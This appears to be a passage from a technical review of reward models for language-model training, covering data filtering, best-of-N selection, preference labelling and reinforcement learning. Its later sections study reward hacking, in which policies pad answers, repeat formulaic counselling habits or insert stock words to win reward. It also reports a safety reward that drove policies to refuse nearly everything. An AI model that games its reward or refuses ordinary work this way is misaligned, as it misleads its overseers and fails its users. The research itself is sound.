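Good filtering can make a large difference to fine-tuning. *3DCodeFactory* (2026) used a judge with written criteria to filter recorded attempts by agents that write code for 3D scenes. Fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on the filtered attempts raised its score on one benchmark from 53.0 to 70.1, while unfiltered attempts raised it to 63.9. Averaged over three benchmarks, filtering added 7.1 points for a 9-billion-parameter model and 3.1 for the larger one. In a blind check by people, 87.2% of the attempts that the filter rejected were defective, and the filter caught 91.1% of the defective attempts.

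Those thresholds work because the scales have a stated meaning, such as 5 for an answer that addresses the request without padding. Bradley-Terry scores have no such meaning. Suppose a good lasagne recipe scores 1 and a bad one −1, while a good program scores 3 and a bad one 1. A threshold of 0.5 keeps the good recipe and both programs. Subtracting 2 from both program scores wouldn't change the training loss, but it would make the filter drop the bad program. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading such scores as absolute utilities for this reason.

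Developers filter data with thresholds on learned rewards. The report on *EuroLLM-9B* (2025), a multilingual model, says that reward scores are uncalibrated but that a threshold of 0.08 gave a good balance between quality and the amount of data kept. Choosing a threshold this way is reasonable if someone inspects the data it removes.

Filtering by reward score may remove more examples from some tasks than from others. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) scored the Tulu training set with FsfairX, the linear-head model from the RLHFlow project. Almost all mathematics and coding examples scored above zero, with a peak between about 1 and 3, while information-seeking, reasoning and data analysis examples centred nearer to zero. A threshold of 0 or 1 would leave a dataset dominated by mathematics and code. The paper attributes the high scores to clear prompts and good answers, but arbitrary score differences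 between prompt types could produce the same pattern. Keeping the same top fraction of each type preserves the mixture, though it can't correct for such differences between prompts of the same type.

### Making scores comparable

One remedy is to also compare answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the Bradley-Terry model allows this. If labellers judge whether a recipe answers its request better than a program answers its own, the two prompts can no longer have unrelated constants. The paper also shows that, under simple assumptions about how quality varies, answers to different prompts differ more in quality on average than answers to the same prompt, which makes the labels more reliable.

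Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, instead let the labeller reject both answers. They fix the score of this third option at zero. With scores a and b for the two answers, the probability of choosing the first is

exp(a) / (1 + exp(a) + exp(b)),

and the 1 in the denominator stands for rejecting both. If the answers score 1 and −1, the labeller chooses the first with probability 0.67, the second with 0.09 and neither with 0.24. If they score −1 and −3, the probabilities are 0.26, 0.04 and 0.71. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model gives the first answer 0.88 in both cases, because the difference is 2 each time. With the extra option, a score above zero means that the answer is more likely to be accepted than rejected when it is the only one on offer.

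HelpSteer2-Preference already let annotators mark both replies as invalid, but it excluded those pairs from training. Rho and Lee argue that such judgements are useful information about what counts as good enough.

### Best-of-N and rejection sampling

In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Rejection sampling starts the same way but uses the selected answers as examples for fine-tuning, so the model learns to write more like its highest-scoring answers. Best-of-N requires extra computation for every request, while rejection sampling does this work once, before training.

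Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of his course on RLHF, gives an example with five prompts and four answers to each.

| Prompt | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Taking the best answer to each prompt selects answers 1, 2, 1, 3 and 4. Taking the five highest scores in the whole table selects two answers to prompt 3 and none to prompt 5, so this rule can favour easy prompts.

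The second rule also brings back the problem of absolute scores because it compares scores across prompts, while selection within a prompt needs only the right order. Adding 0.3 to every score for prompt 5 changes neither the Bradley-Terry loss nor the best answer to each prompt, but the top five overall then include two answers to prompt 5 and none to prompt 1.

Meta used rejection sampling for several generations of Llama. For *Llama 2* (2023), it generated candidates only with the 70-billion-parameter chat model and trained the smaller models on the selected answers, which passed on some of the larger model's ability. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta typically drew 10 to 30 answers per prompt from the best current model. Lambert recommends generating with enough randomness to make the candidates differ, and drawing a similar number of them because selection from too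 few is noisy.

Newer recipes often combine selection with a threshold. In *RubricHub* (2026), several models answer each question, and a grader adds up the weights of the written criteria that each answer meets. The team discards answers below a threshold and trains on the best of the rest, so a question contributes nothing if all its answers fall below the threshold. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for robots and other physical agents, describes sampling four reasoning attempts per question and keeping those whose final answer passes an automatic check.

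All these methods throw away the low-scoring answers. *RIFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Huawei, instead weights every answer by its reward, so that the bad ones also provide a training signal. This consistently beat rejection sampling in the paper's mathematics experiments.

### When more samples help and when they hurt

If 10% of a model's answers to a prompt are acceptable, at least one of 16 independent answers will be acceptable 81% of the time. Whether the user receives an acceptable answer then depends on the reward model. If two independent answers to a programming problem each have a 50% chance of being correct, exactly one is correct half the time. A reward model that picks the correct one in 74% of those cases raises the success rate from 50% to 62%, while one that picks it in 44% lowers the rate to 47%.

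*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), the source of the PPE Preference and PPE Correctness scores given earlier. On its pairs of correct and incorrect programs, OffsetBias preferred the correct program 74% of the time and the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model 44%. A baseline that judged by verbosity scored 31%. When the reward models chose among up to 32 programs, many made worse choices as the number of programs grew.

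General accuracy is still a good guide to selection on average. The 0.87 correlation reported earlier comes from a test in which Malik and colleagues had each reward model choose among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B on seven tasks. RewardBench 2's factuality section best predicted the average result, and its mathematics section predicted results on mathematics and coding tasks especially well. A developer interested in one task should probably look at the matching section before the overall score.

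Selection can also return the least bad of many unacceptable answers. If only 1% of answers are acceptable, 85% of sets of 16 contain none. Rho and Lee showed the effect in a small experiment in which a 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 model continued film reviews. A sentiment classifier was used in place of human judges, and answers it rated positive counted as acceptable. As N rose from 1 to 32, the average quality of the selected answers improved, but the number of unacceptable answers that the reward model scored above zero rose from 104 to 210.

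Their remedy is a threshold that rises with N. Suppose that, on hard prompts, 90% of single answers score below zero. For 16 answers, the threshold rises to the score that 99.34% of answers fall below, because 0.9934 to the power of 16 is 0.90. The best of 16 then passes as often as a single answer passes a threshold of zero. In the experiment, the model wrote up to two batches of 16 answers, stopping after the first if its best answer passed. This reduced the 210 false acceptances to 63, while average quality fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. If nothing passes, a customer service system could hand the conversation to a person.

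### Matching the design to the use

The table compares the designs on both demands. The last column gives the number of passes through a network needed to pick the best of 16 answers.

| Design | Can it score one example for a filter? | Passes for 16 answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear head, Bradley-Terry loss | Yes, but scores can shift between prompts | 16 |
| Linear head trained on ratings | Yes, on the scale of the ratings | 16 |
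| "Yes" token for one answer | Yes, as a probability | 16 |
| Verdict token for two answers | No, it needs a second answer | 30 |
| Implicit reward | Yes, but scores can shift between prompts | 32 |
| Reasoning model with a written score | Yes, on a coarse scale with many ties | 16, each with an analysis |

A model that only compares pairs of answers is poorly suited to filtering, because a training example usually has no second answer to compare it with. To use such a model as a filter, a developer has to generate a reference answer for every prompt and keep the examples that beat it. The result then depends on the reference, since a mediocre answer passes against a poor one and an excellent answer may fail against another excellent one. The model can also judge one answer better when both are wrong.

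The implicit reward also lacks a common scale, because it leaves out the prompt-dependent term β log Z(x).

Running time can determine the choice of model for a large corpus. At the speeds Wu's group measured, a Qwen3 8B judge on one graphics card would take 33 hours to give a million first-token verdicts and 302 days to write a million analyses, without batching. EvalForge's small encoder would take about 11 hours to process a million answers on an ordinary CPU. A small encoder is therefore attractive as a first filter on text like its training data, with a larger model judging whatever remains. On unfamiliar text, the encoder's low accuracy could outweigh its speed advantage.

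### Turning scores into preference labels

A reward model can also replace the people who label preference pairs. A language model writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and software uses the scores to pick a chosen and a rejected answer. Developers then use the pairs to train a new policy with DPO or to train another reward model. This is called AI feedback, a term that also covers labels from prompted language models.

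How the rejected answer is chosen affects what a reward model learns from preference pairs. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) analyses pairs in which the chosen answer is the best of N and the rejected one is an independent random answer. If there are no ties and training succeeds fully, a Bradley-Terry model trained on such pairs learns from the labels alone to rank any two answers in the same order as the reward used to select the chosen ones.

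Teams also drop uninformative pairs. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), a paper on translating a network's internal activity into text, scores eight candidates, pairs the best with the worst, and keeps the pair only if their rewards differ by more than 0.2. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a data curation toolkit, instead requires the chosen answer to clear a threshold and the rejected answer to miss it. With a threshold of 0.7, CuratorKIT would drop a pair with scores of 0.95 and 0.72 and keep one with 0.72 and 0.68, while the gap rule would do the opposite. The gap rule looks better for teaching a preference, since a difference of 0.04 could easily be noise, but the threshold never marks an acceptable answer as rejected.

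For the Swiss open model *Apertus* (2025), developers scored answers with a linear-head model, the Llama 8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2, and trained on the resulting scores and rankings without generating new answers. They used the linear-head model only for uncontroversial prompts, where most people agree on what makes an answer good. The final training stage of the 8-billion-parameter *Apertus 1.5* (2026) uses a judge that reads the project's charter and an answer, then writes advice on improving the answer. A linear head can't write such advice, which contains more information than a label.

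Even a large language model may label preferences better when it scores each answer separately than when it compares two answers. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) tested both methods with Llama 3.1 405B on three sets of 1,000 human-labelled pairs. Separate scores agreed with the human labels on 79.3% of summary pairs, 74.3% of helpfulness pairs and 81.6% of harmlessness pairs, compared with 72.8%, 68.1% and 60.3% for pairwise verdicts. The pairwise figures average agreement over both orders of the answers, so a verdict that changes with the order counts as half right. Averaging the model's probabilities over both orders before choosing a winner could narrow the gap.

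Scoring single answers also takes much less compute than comparing every pair. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (NVIDIA, 2026) does compare every pair of answers to a prompt, using a 235-billion-parameter judge, but it uses the verdicts as rewards during training.

### Nine labellers and 12,190 votes

In 2024, the PPE team tested how much the choice of labeller matters to the people who use the trained model. They took 7,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers, and 1,000 from two academic benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generated 16 answers to each prompt, 128,000 in total.

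Nine reward models scored these answers. Each model's highest-scoring answer became the chosen one, and the rejected answer came from a randomly drawn rank, which was the same for all nine models. The team then used DPO to train nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one on each set of labels. Only the labels differed between copies, so differences in the votes had to come from the labels or from chance.

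The trained models competed on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, along with three untrained Llama models, and received 12,190 votes. The table shows the results and two measures of each labeller on difficult prompts. Accuracy is the percentage of votes that the labeller predicts correctly. Rank correlation measures how closely the labeller's ranking of 20 chat models matches the users' ranking, with 100 as a perfect match.

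| Labeller | Arena score of the trained model | 95% interval | Accuracy | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Athene 70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 | 66.6 | 93.2 |
| Athene 8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 | 64.6 | 90.5 |
| InternLM2 7B | 1204 | 1194–1212 | 62.1 | 76.1 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 | 59.1 | 69.0 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 1189 | 1181–1198 | 60.6 | 89.2 |
| None (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) | 1178 | 1168–1187 | – | – |
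| Older Skywork, Llama 8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 | 62.4 | 88.1 |
| Older Skywork, Gemma 27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 56.6 | 95.5 |
| InternLM2 20B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 61.0 | 76.4 |
| Nemotron 340B | 1172 | 1163–1180 | 59.3 | 86.0 |

Labels from five of the nine labellers produced models that scored above the original. The other four models scored slightly below it, with overlapping intervals, so their labels probably made little difference. The best model scored 38 points above the original, which means it would win about 55% of direct comparisons between the two. It came close to Llama 3.1 70B Instruct without further training, which scored 1228. A labeller's size was a poor guide to the quality of its labels, since the largest labeller came last and InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter model did better than its 20-billion-parameter one.

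Accuracy on individual human preferences was the best predictor of the final Arena score, with a correlation of about 0.7 in the table, compared with about zero for rank correlation. The Gemma-based Skywork model ranks the 20 chat models almost perfectly but has the lowest accuracy of the nine, and its labels were among the least useful. A ranking of chat models averages over many answers, so individual errors cancel, whereas DPO trains on each label separately. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, their summary of the work, Frick, Li and colleagues therefore suggest using accuracy to choose a labeller and rank correlation to choose a judge for comparing models.

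Among the tests with checkable answers, mathematics was the best predictor. A labeller's results on its weakest kinds of prompt also predicted the outcome better than its average did. The correlation for accuracy peaked at 0.80 when the team gave most weight to these weak categories. The team suspects that training exploits any area where the reward model is unreliable.

These correlations are imprecise. With nine models, the benchmark's headline figure of 0.77 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The team also compared dozens of combinations of measure and category, so the best results may be partly due to chance. Accuracy also had an advantage because its test pairs, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena. When the team corrected the final scores for style, the human preference measures predicted them slightly less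 well, while the measures based on correct answers did as well as before.

### Keeping pairs with a large reward gap

Reward models can also filter the human-labelled pairs that train their successors. Skywork AI did this by checking whether its reward models agreed with each label. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, trained a first reward model on all the pairs, sorted the pairs by the absolute difference between the two responses' scores, kept the fraction with the largest differences and trained a second reward model on it. Any constant that a prompt adds to both scores cancels out in the difference, so this filter doesn't need scores to be comparable across prompts.

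Lin and colleagues start from the fact that most pairs have only one label. If p is the share of labellers who would prefer the chosen answer and d is c − r, the average loss with a label from everyone would be −log σ(d) + (1 − p)d. This is the label-smoothing loss with 1 − p in place of ε. With one label, the loss is only −log σ(d), so it leaves out (1 − p)d. If d is 1, the missing term is 0.4 when 60% of labellers agree and 0.05 when 95% do. Lin and colleagues conclude that pairs with strong and consistent preferences bring the training loss closer to the ideal one.

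The derivation treats p and d as unrelated, but the filter uses the reward model's estimate, p = σ(d). With that estimate, the missing term is d / (1 + exp(d)), which is zero for a tie, peaks at 0.28 when d is about 1.3, and shrinks for larger gaps. The theory therefore supports keeping large gaps but does not explain why the smallest gaps would be harmful.

Unreliable labels are a simpler explanation. The team had GPT-4 judge 512 of the pairs 12 times each. Its judgements matched the original label less than half the time in the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps, and 83% of the time in the fifth with the largest.

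The next table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's answer over the chosen answer in Anthropic's dialogues. The first three rows use PPO with the second reward model, and the last uses DPO. The percentages in brackets show the share of pairs kept.

| Policy | Before training | All pairs | Random subset | Largest gaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 44.1 | 64.8 | 61.5 (70%) | 69.9 (40%) |
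| Llama 2 7B | 53.1 | 80.1 | 80.5 (40%) | 89.8 (60%) |
| Mistral 7B | 47.1 | 64.3 | 68.8 (60%) | 75.0 (50%) |
| Llama 2 7B, DPO | 53.1 | 66.8 | 62.2 (90%) | 73.6 (60%) |

Filtering beats training on all the pairs by 5 to 11 points. For each method, the table shows the share of pairs that scored best, chosen after seeing the results, which inflates the scores of both the filter and the random subsets. Keeping too few pairs can lower performance, perhaps because only simple preferences remain.

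The filtered reward models were about as accurate on held-out pairs as those trained on random subsets, but they gave the chosen answers higher Bradley-Terry probabilities. Accuracy alone would not have shown the benefit to the policy. Because the filter uses the absolute difference, it also keeps pairs where the first reward model scored the rejected answer well above the chosen one. Some of those labels are surely mistakes, which a check like Skywork's would catch.

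### Ratings of a whole conversation

The labels can also stand for something more specific than general quality. In *Training Dialogue Systems by AI Feedback for Improving Overall Dialogue Impression*, Yoshida, Mizukami and colleagues (2025) tried to improve 12 impressions a conversation leaves on the user, such as empathy, consistency and trust. They used 1,600 Japanese conversations between people and a chatbot, each 32 turns long and rated by humans from 0 to 10 on every impression.

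They put a linear head on a 7-billion-parameter decoder-only model and trained it by regression to predict these ratings. On held-out conversations, its predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.76 to 0.89, depending on the impression. A 1.8-billion-parameter version reached 0.32 to 0.55, and GPT-3.5, which was only prompted, reached 0.18 to 0.41. Before this training, the 7-billion-parameter model gave many conversations the same score, and its scores hardly correlated with people's ratings.

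The team then used the reward model to label preferences. Two 7-billion-parameter chat models each wrote two replies to conversations from another dataset. For each impression, the team marked the reply with the higher predicted rating as chosen and trained a separate policy on the pairs with DPO. This raised the average predicted rating by about half a point.

A human rater also compared 100 replies for each impression. For one of the chat models, the rater judged the DPO version at least as empathetic as the original in 84% of cases and its personality at least as noticeable in 83%. For ease of conversation, the figure was only 47%, which does not indicate improvement because ties count in the DPO version's favour. The labeller was trained on 32-turn conversations but used on four-turn ones, which may have made its ratings less reliable.

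### How errors pass to the trained model

Random labelling errors do less damage than systematic ones. Suppose 70% of people prefer a certain kind of reply, and the labeller flips 20% of labels at random. The labels then favour that reply 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). The preference is weaker but still correct, and more data makes it easier to learn. But if the wrong labels all favour longer replies, more data also makes that bias easier to learn.

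Picking the highest-scoring of many candidates strengthens such errors. Suppose a labeller's score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 answers is on average 1.25 above the mean in both quality and error. A perfect labeller would pick one that is on average 1.77 above the mean in quality. If the error depends on something visible, such as length or a confident tone, the chosen answers share that feature and the trained model can learn to produce it.

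Yoshida and colleagues found an error of this kind in their reward model, which gave high ratings to dull replies, such as "Yes" or "I think it's good", as long as they sounded natural. They suspect that the human ratings it learned from partly reflected naturalness, whichever impression the annotators were supposed to rate. They also trained policies directly on the model's scores with PPO, and they attribute those policies' dull replies to the error. With DPO, a dull reply could be chosen only if it was one of the two candidates and scored higher than the other.

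The reward model could not have revealed this problem, because it rated the dull replies highly. Any test that grades the trained model with the labeller, or with another reward model trained on similar preferences, misses such problems for the same reason. The team noticed the dull replies by reading them.

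## Using the reward in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates new answers at every step, whereas filtering data or picking the best of several samples uses answers that already exist. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the policy drifts towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including answers it overrates. The training algorithm also needs a single number for each answer, which only some reward model designs produce directly.

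### Getting a number from each design

A linear head returns a number, which can be used directly as the reward. *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* (Zhou, Ji and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual PPO setup, in which the algorithm receives this number at the answer's end marker and zero at every earlier token. Implicit rewards and "Yes"-token models also score one answer at a time, so they need no conversion either.

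A verdict about a pair does need one. The standard method is to compare the policy's answer with a reference answer to the same prompt. Write a for the score of the policy's answer and b for the score of the reference. According to the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that the policy's answer wins is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))).

The probability that it loses is 1 − P = exp(−(a − b)) / (1 + exp(−(a − b))). Dividing the first by the second gives P / (1 − P) = exp(a − b), so

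log(P / (1 − P)) = a − b.

The log-odds of the verdict are therefore the difference between two scores that the model does not compute separately. If the rice-flour reply beats the garlic bread reply with a probability of 0.62, its reward is log(0.62 / 0.38), or 0.49. The garlic bread reply is the reference, so its reward is zero.

Log-odds rewards have no upper limit. A probability of 0.99 gives a reward of 4.6, and *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) points out that under the Bradley-Terry model a probability of 1 would give an infinite one. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, avoid this by using the probability itself as the reward, averaged over both orders of the answers. Raising the log-odds by 1 then lifts the reward from 0.62 to 0.82 for a close pair, but only from 0.99 to 0.996 for an answer that already wins easily.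 They argue that this keeps training from pushing the policy toward ever larger wins on the same prompts.

The reference answer complicates PPO, which also trains a value model to predict the reward from the text so far. The policy doesn't receive the reference as input, so a value model that does has different information from the policy. Without the reference, though, the value model predicts the reward poorly. Xu and colleagues proposed training a second reward model to imitate the pairwise verdicts while scoring one answer at a time, then using its scores to train the value model.

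The reference can also come from the policy. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) picks one answer at random from the group that the policy wrote for a prompt. Answers that beat it get +1 and the others get −1. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) also uses a random reference, which gets a reward of 0. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead compares every answer with all the others and uses its share of wins as the reward. With eight answers in a group, training took about six times as long as with a judge that scored single answers.

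When a judge model writes out its judgement, software reads the score from a fixed place in the text. In *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026), the judgement ends with a whole number from 0 to 5 in square brackets. Such a coarse scale produces many ties, and GRPO learns nothing from a group of responses that all have the same score. Liu and colleagues got finer rewards from a scale of 0 to 9 by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. If the judge gives 7 a probability of 60%, 8 a probability of 30% and 6 a probability of 10%, the reward is 7.2.

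A correctly formatted score can still be a poor reward. *R3* (2025) reports that DPO with reward models of similar size generally gave stronger and steadier results than GRPO with scores from its generative model. The paper attributes this to poorly calibrated scores, because GRPO uses the differences between scores, while DPO only needs to know which of two responses is better.

### The closeness penalty

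Most recipes include the penalty for drifting away from the reference model that appeared in the derivation of DPO. With the same symbols, training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log(P(y | x) / P_ref(y | x)),

where β again sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

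Suppose β is 0.1 and the rice-flour reply has a reward of 0.49. If training has raised its log-probability from −120 to −118, the penalty is 0.2 and the net reward is 0.29. If training has raised it to −110 instead, the penalty is 1.0 and the net reward is −0.51.

The choice of β strongly affects the policy, because the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to exp(r / β). A reward gap of 0.49 between two answers changes their relative probability by a factor of 2.7 if β is 0.5, and by a factor of 134 if β is 0.1. For this reason, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that small errors in a reward model can cause large changes in the policy. Log-odds against a fixed reference lead to the same best policy as the underlying scores, because the two differ only by a constant for each prompt.

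### Small reward differences slow learning

Two reward models can rank every answer identically and still train a policy at very different speeds. If the policy is equally likely to give either of two answers, a reward model that scores them 1 and 0 pushes it strongly towards the better answer, while one that scores them 0.51 and 0.50 barely pushes it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this difference with the reward variance, the average squared distance between an answer's reward and the policy's mean reward for that prompt. The variance is 0.25 for the first model and 0.000025 for the second.

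The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount provably grows at least in proportion to the variance of the reward to the power of −1/3. When the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this lower bound rises tenfold. The result holds however accurate the reward model is.

To test it, the team used ArmoRM, an existing linear-head model, in place of human judgement and called its scores the true reward. They trained five reward models on its preferences, varying the share of training pairs that came from the policy's own answers. A sixth kept ArmoRM's exact ranking but moved the scores closer together. All rewards were on a common scale. The table shows four of the six models and the true reward.

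| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers (%) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

When a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy was trained on these rewards, the reward model with the perfect ranking raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on an imperfect reward model even worked better than training on the true reward directly. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The correlation with accuracy is negative largely because of the sixth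 model, which the team built to be accurate and slow. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

High reward variance doesn't help for long if the reward model is inaccurate. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the least accurate one had the highest variance with every starting policy. Training with it raised its own reward fastest, but without a matching rise in the true reward. Which of the four worked best also depended on the starting policy, because a reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's typical answers and nearly identical scores to another's. In best-of-N selection, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

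The link between variance and speed is why the larger reward margins of linear heads may be an advantage over implicit rewards.

An obvious remedy is to stretch the scores, which GRPO does automatically when it divides by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 0.51 and four score 0.50, their advantages become +1 and −1, the same as if the scores had been 1 and 0. But a difference of 0.01 may be noise, and the policy then learns from it as strongly as from a real difference. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) attributes failures in image generation to this effect. With one scoring model, the reward kept rising while the images began to collapse around step 160, with severely oversaturated colours. Rewards based on comparisons between images kept a wider spread, and training was more stable.

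### Answers that score well without being good

Reward hacking occurs when training raises the reward without improving the answers. It can happen even when the reward model is accurate on average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of RLHF, explains that optimisation concentrates on the answers whose reward is too high. Test pairs may contain very few such answers.

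Suppose all answers are equally good, and a reward model scores them correctly except for one kind, which it scores 3 points too high. The starting policy writes that kind once in 1,000 answers, so the error barely affects the reward model's accuracy. But under the best policy for this reward, the overrated kind makes up 2% of answers if the penalty weight β is 1, 29% if β is 0.5, and practically all of them if β is 0.1. A strong penalty limits the damage, but it also limits real improvements, because it depends only on how far the policy has moved.

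Linear-head models have many such weaknesses. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight of these models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of a good answer and one written to exploit a known weakness. They scored the good answer higher in 67.5 to 84.1% of pairs, and each handled at least one type of exploit poorly. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones on most types. Because the pairs were fixed, the test identifies weaknesses but doesn't measure how quickly a policy would find them.

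### Length bias and the sequence-to-sequence reward model

In early RLHF, the best-known way for a policy to exploit the reward model was to write longer outputs. Zhou and colleagues studied this in 2024 with dialogue summaries, using preference pairs that GPT-4 had labelled. The chosen summary was the longer one in 61% of the pairs. This slight bias was enough for PPO with an ordinary scalar reward model to make the summaries 10 to 12% longer.

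Their alternative was a reward model that writes text. It learns to output the chosen answer whether it is given the rejected answer or the chosen one. To score a new answer, software compares it with the reward model's output token by token. Each matching token earns +1 until the first difference. After that, a token that differs gets −1 and a matching one gets 0. The table shows the average summary length and the win rate against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4.

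| Training | Length, Gemma 2B | Wins (%) | Length, Llama 2 7B | Wins (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before PPO | 147.3 | 50 | 146.7 | 50 |
| PPO, scalar reward | 162.2 | 61 | 164.1 | 54 |
| PPO, token rewards added into one score | 145.3 | 80 | 144.2 | 78 |
| PPO, separate token rewards | 149.2 | 83 | 145.0 | 81 |

In the third row, the policy gets one number per answer, as it would from a linear head. The length bias still disappears, so finer feedback is not the main reason for the improvement. Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to the richer training task, but the scoring rule itself also discourages padding, because nothing after the first difference can earn a positive reward. When they kept only the negative scores, the 7-billion-parameter policy wrote nothing in 86% of cases.

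Token rewards also reduced excessive refusals. PPO with a scalar reward for safety drove the policies towards refusing everything, and the 7-billion-parameter model's helpfulness score fell from −2.65 to −12.23. With token rewards, the score fell only to −4.03, and the safety win rate was higher. GPT-4 judged both safety and the summaries, and the models are small and old by now, so these results are best read as an early demonstration that the form of the reward can change which habits a policy learns.

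### Penalties that change during training

By 2026, policies were learning subtler habits than writing long answers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas et al., 2026) studied two tasks whose answers no program can check: replying to a patient as a counsellor and writing a short story. A reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences scored the replies, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on readers' preferences scored the stories. Both were trained with the Bradley-Terry loss and return one number. The policy was a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, trained for 200 steps with 16 answers to each of 32 prompts per step.

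Their method, Dynalize, adds penalties while training runs. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent answers with their scores. It looks for bad habits in the answers that scored above their group's average and may describe one of them as a new penalty. The habit has to appear in answers to at least two prompts. A smaller model then checks every answer against the current list, and the training reward becomes

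reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply.

A counselling reply with a score of 1.4 and two bad habits gets 0.4 after penalties, less than a plainer reply with a score of 0.9 and no bad habits. A penalty is removed from the list once no sampled answer triggers it. The reward model still scores every other aspect of the answer.

The team measured quality with two outside benchmarks. MindEval rates simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing rates stories from 0 to 100. In the table, "late" is the average over steps 150 to 200.

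| Task and training | Best benchmark score | Late benchmark score | Late reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

With the reward model alone, the reward kept rising while the benchmark score peaked and then fell. Training with Dynalize ended with a lower reward but better answers than the first run produced even at its peak, so stopping that run early would not have matched it.

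GLM 5.2 also simulated the patient and graded both benchmarks, so its grades could have favoured policies trained on its own penalties. Grades from two other language models on the same counselling conversations showed similar or larger advantages at the end of training, but no people judged the results.

### The habits the policies learned

Most of the habits were harmless in a single answer. When the policy was trained with the reward model alone, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. Replies also restated the patient's words at length, asked several questions at once, offered menus of options and explained techniques nobody had asked about. By the end of training, over 90% of replies showed at least one of the 20 habits Dynalize had found, and the average reply showed more than four. With Dynalize, the average was below two. Some of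 that drop is expected, because the policy was trained with penalties on those same habits.

MindEval supports the same conclusion independently of the list. The two late policies differed most in how natural and unformulaic their replies were, 2.52 compared with 3.66.

The stories became longer, with repeated endings and larger stakes. By the end of training, almost all of them contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The habits also spread to the reasoning that the policy writes before its story, which the reward model never scores. The share of reasoning texts that named the internet forum the prompts came from grew from 1% to 59%.

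Baldo and colleagues tested whether longer training conversations would help, since a reward model given earlier replies that all start with "Okay" could score the next one lower. Each conversation had a simulated patient and up to four counsellor replies. The training reward was the average score of the replies, and each kind of habit counted once per conversation. With the reward model alone, MindEval scores again rose and then fell as the reward kept climbing, but with Dynalize they stayed high. Some of the habits were the same as before, including stacked questions and menus of options.

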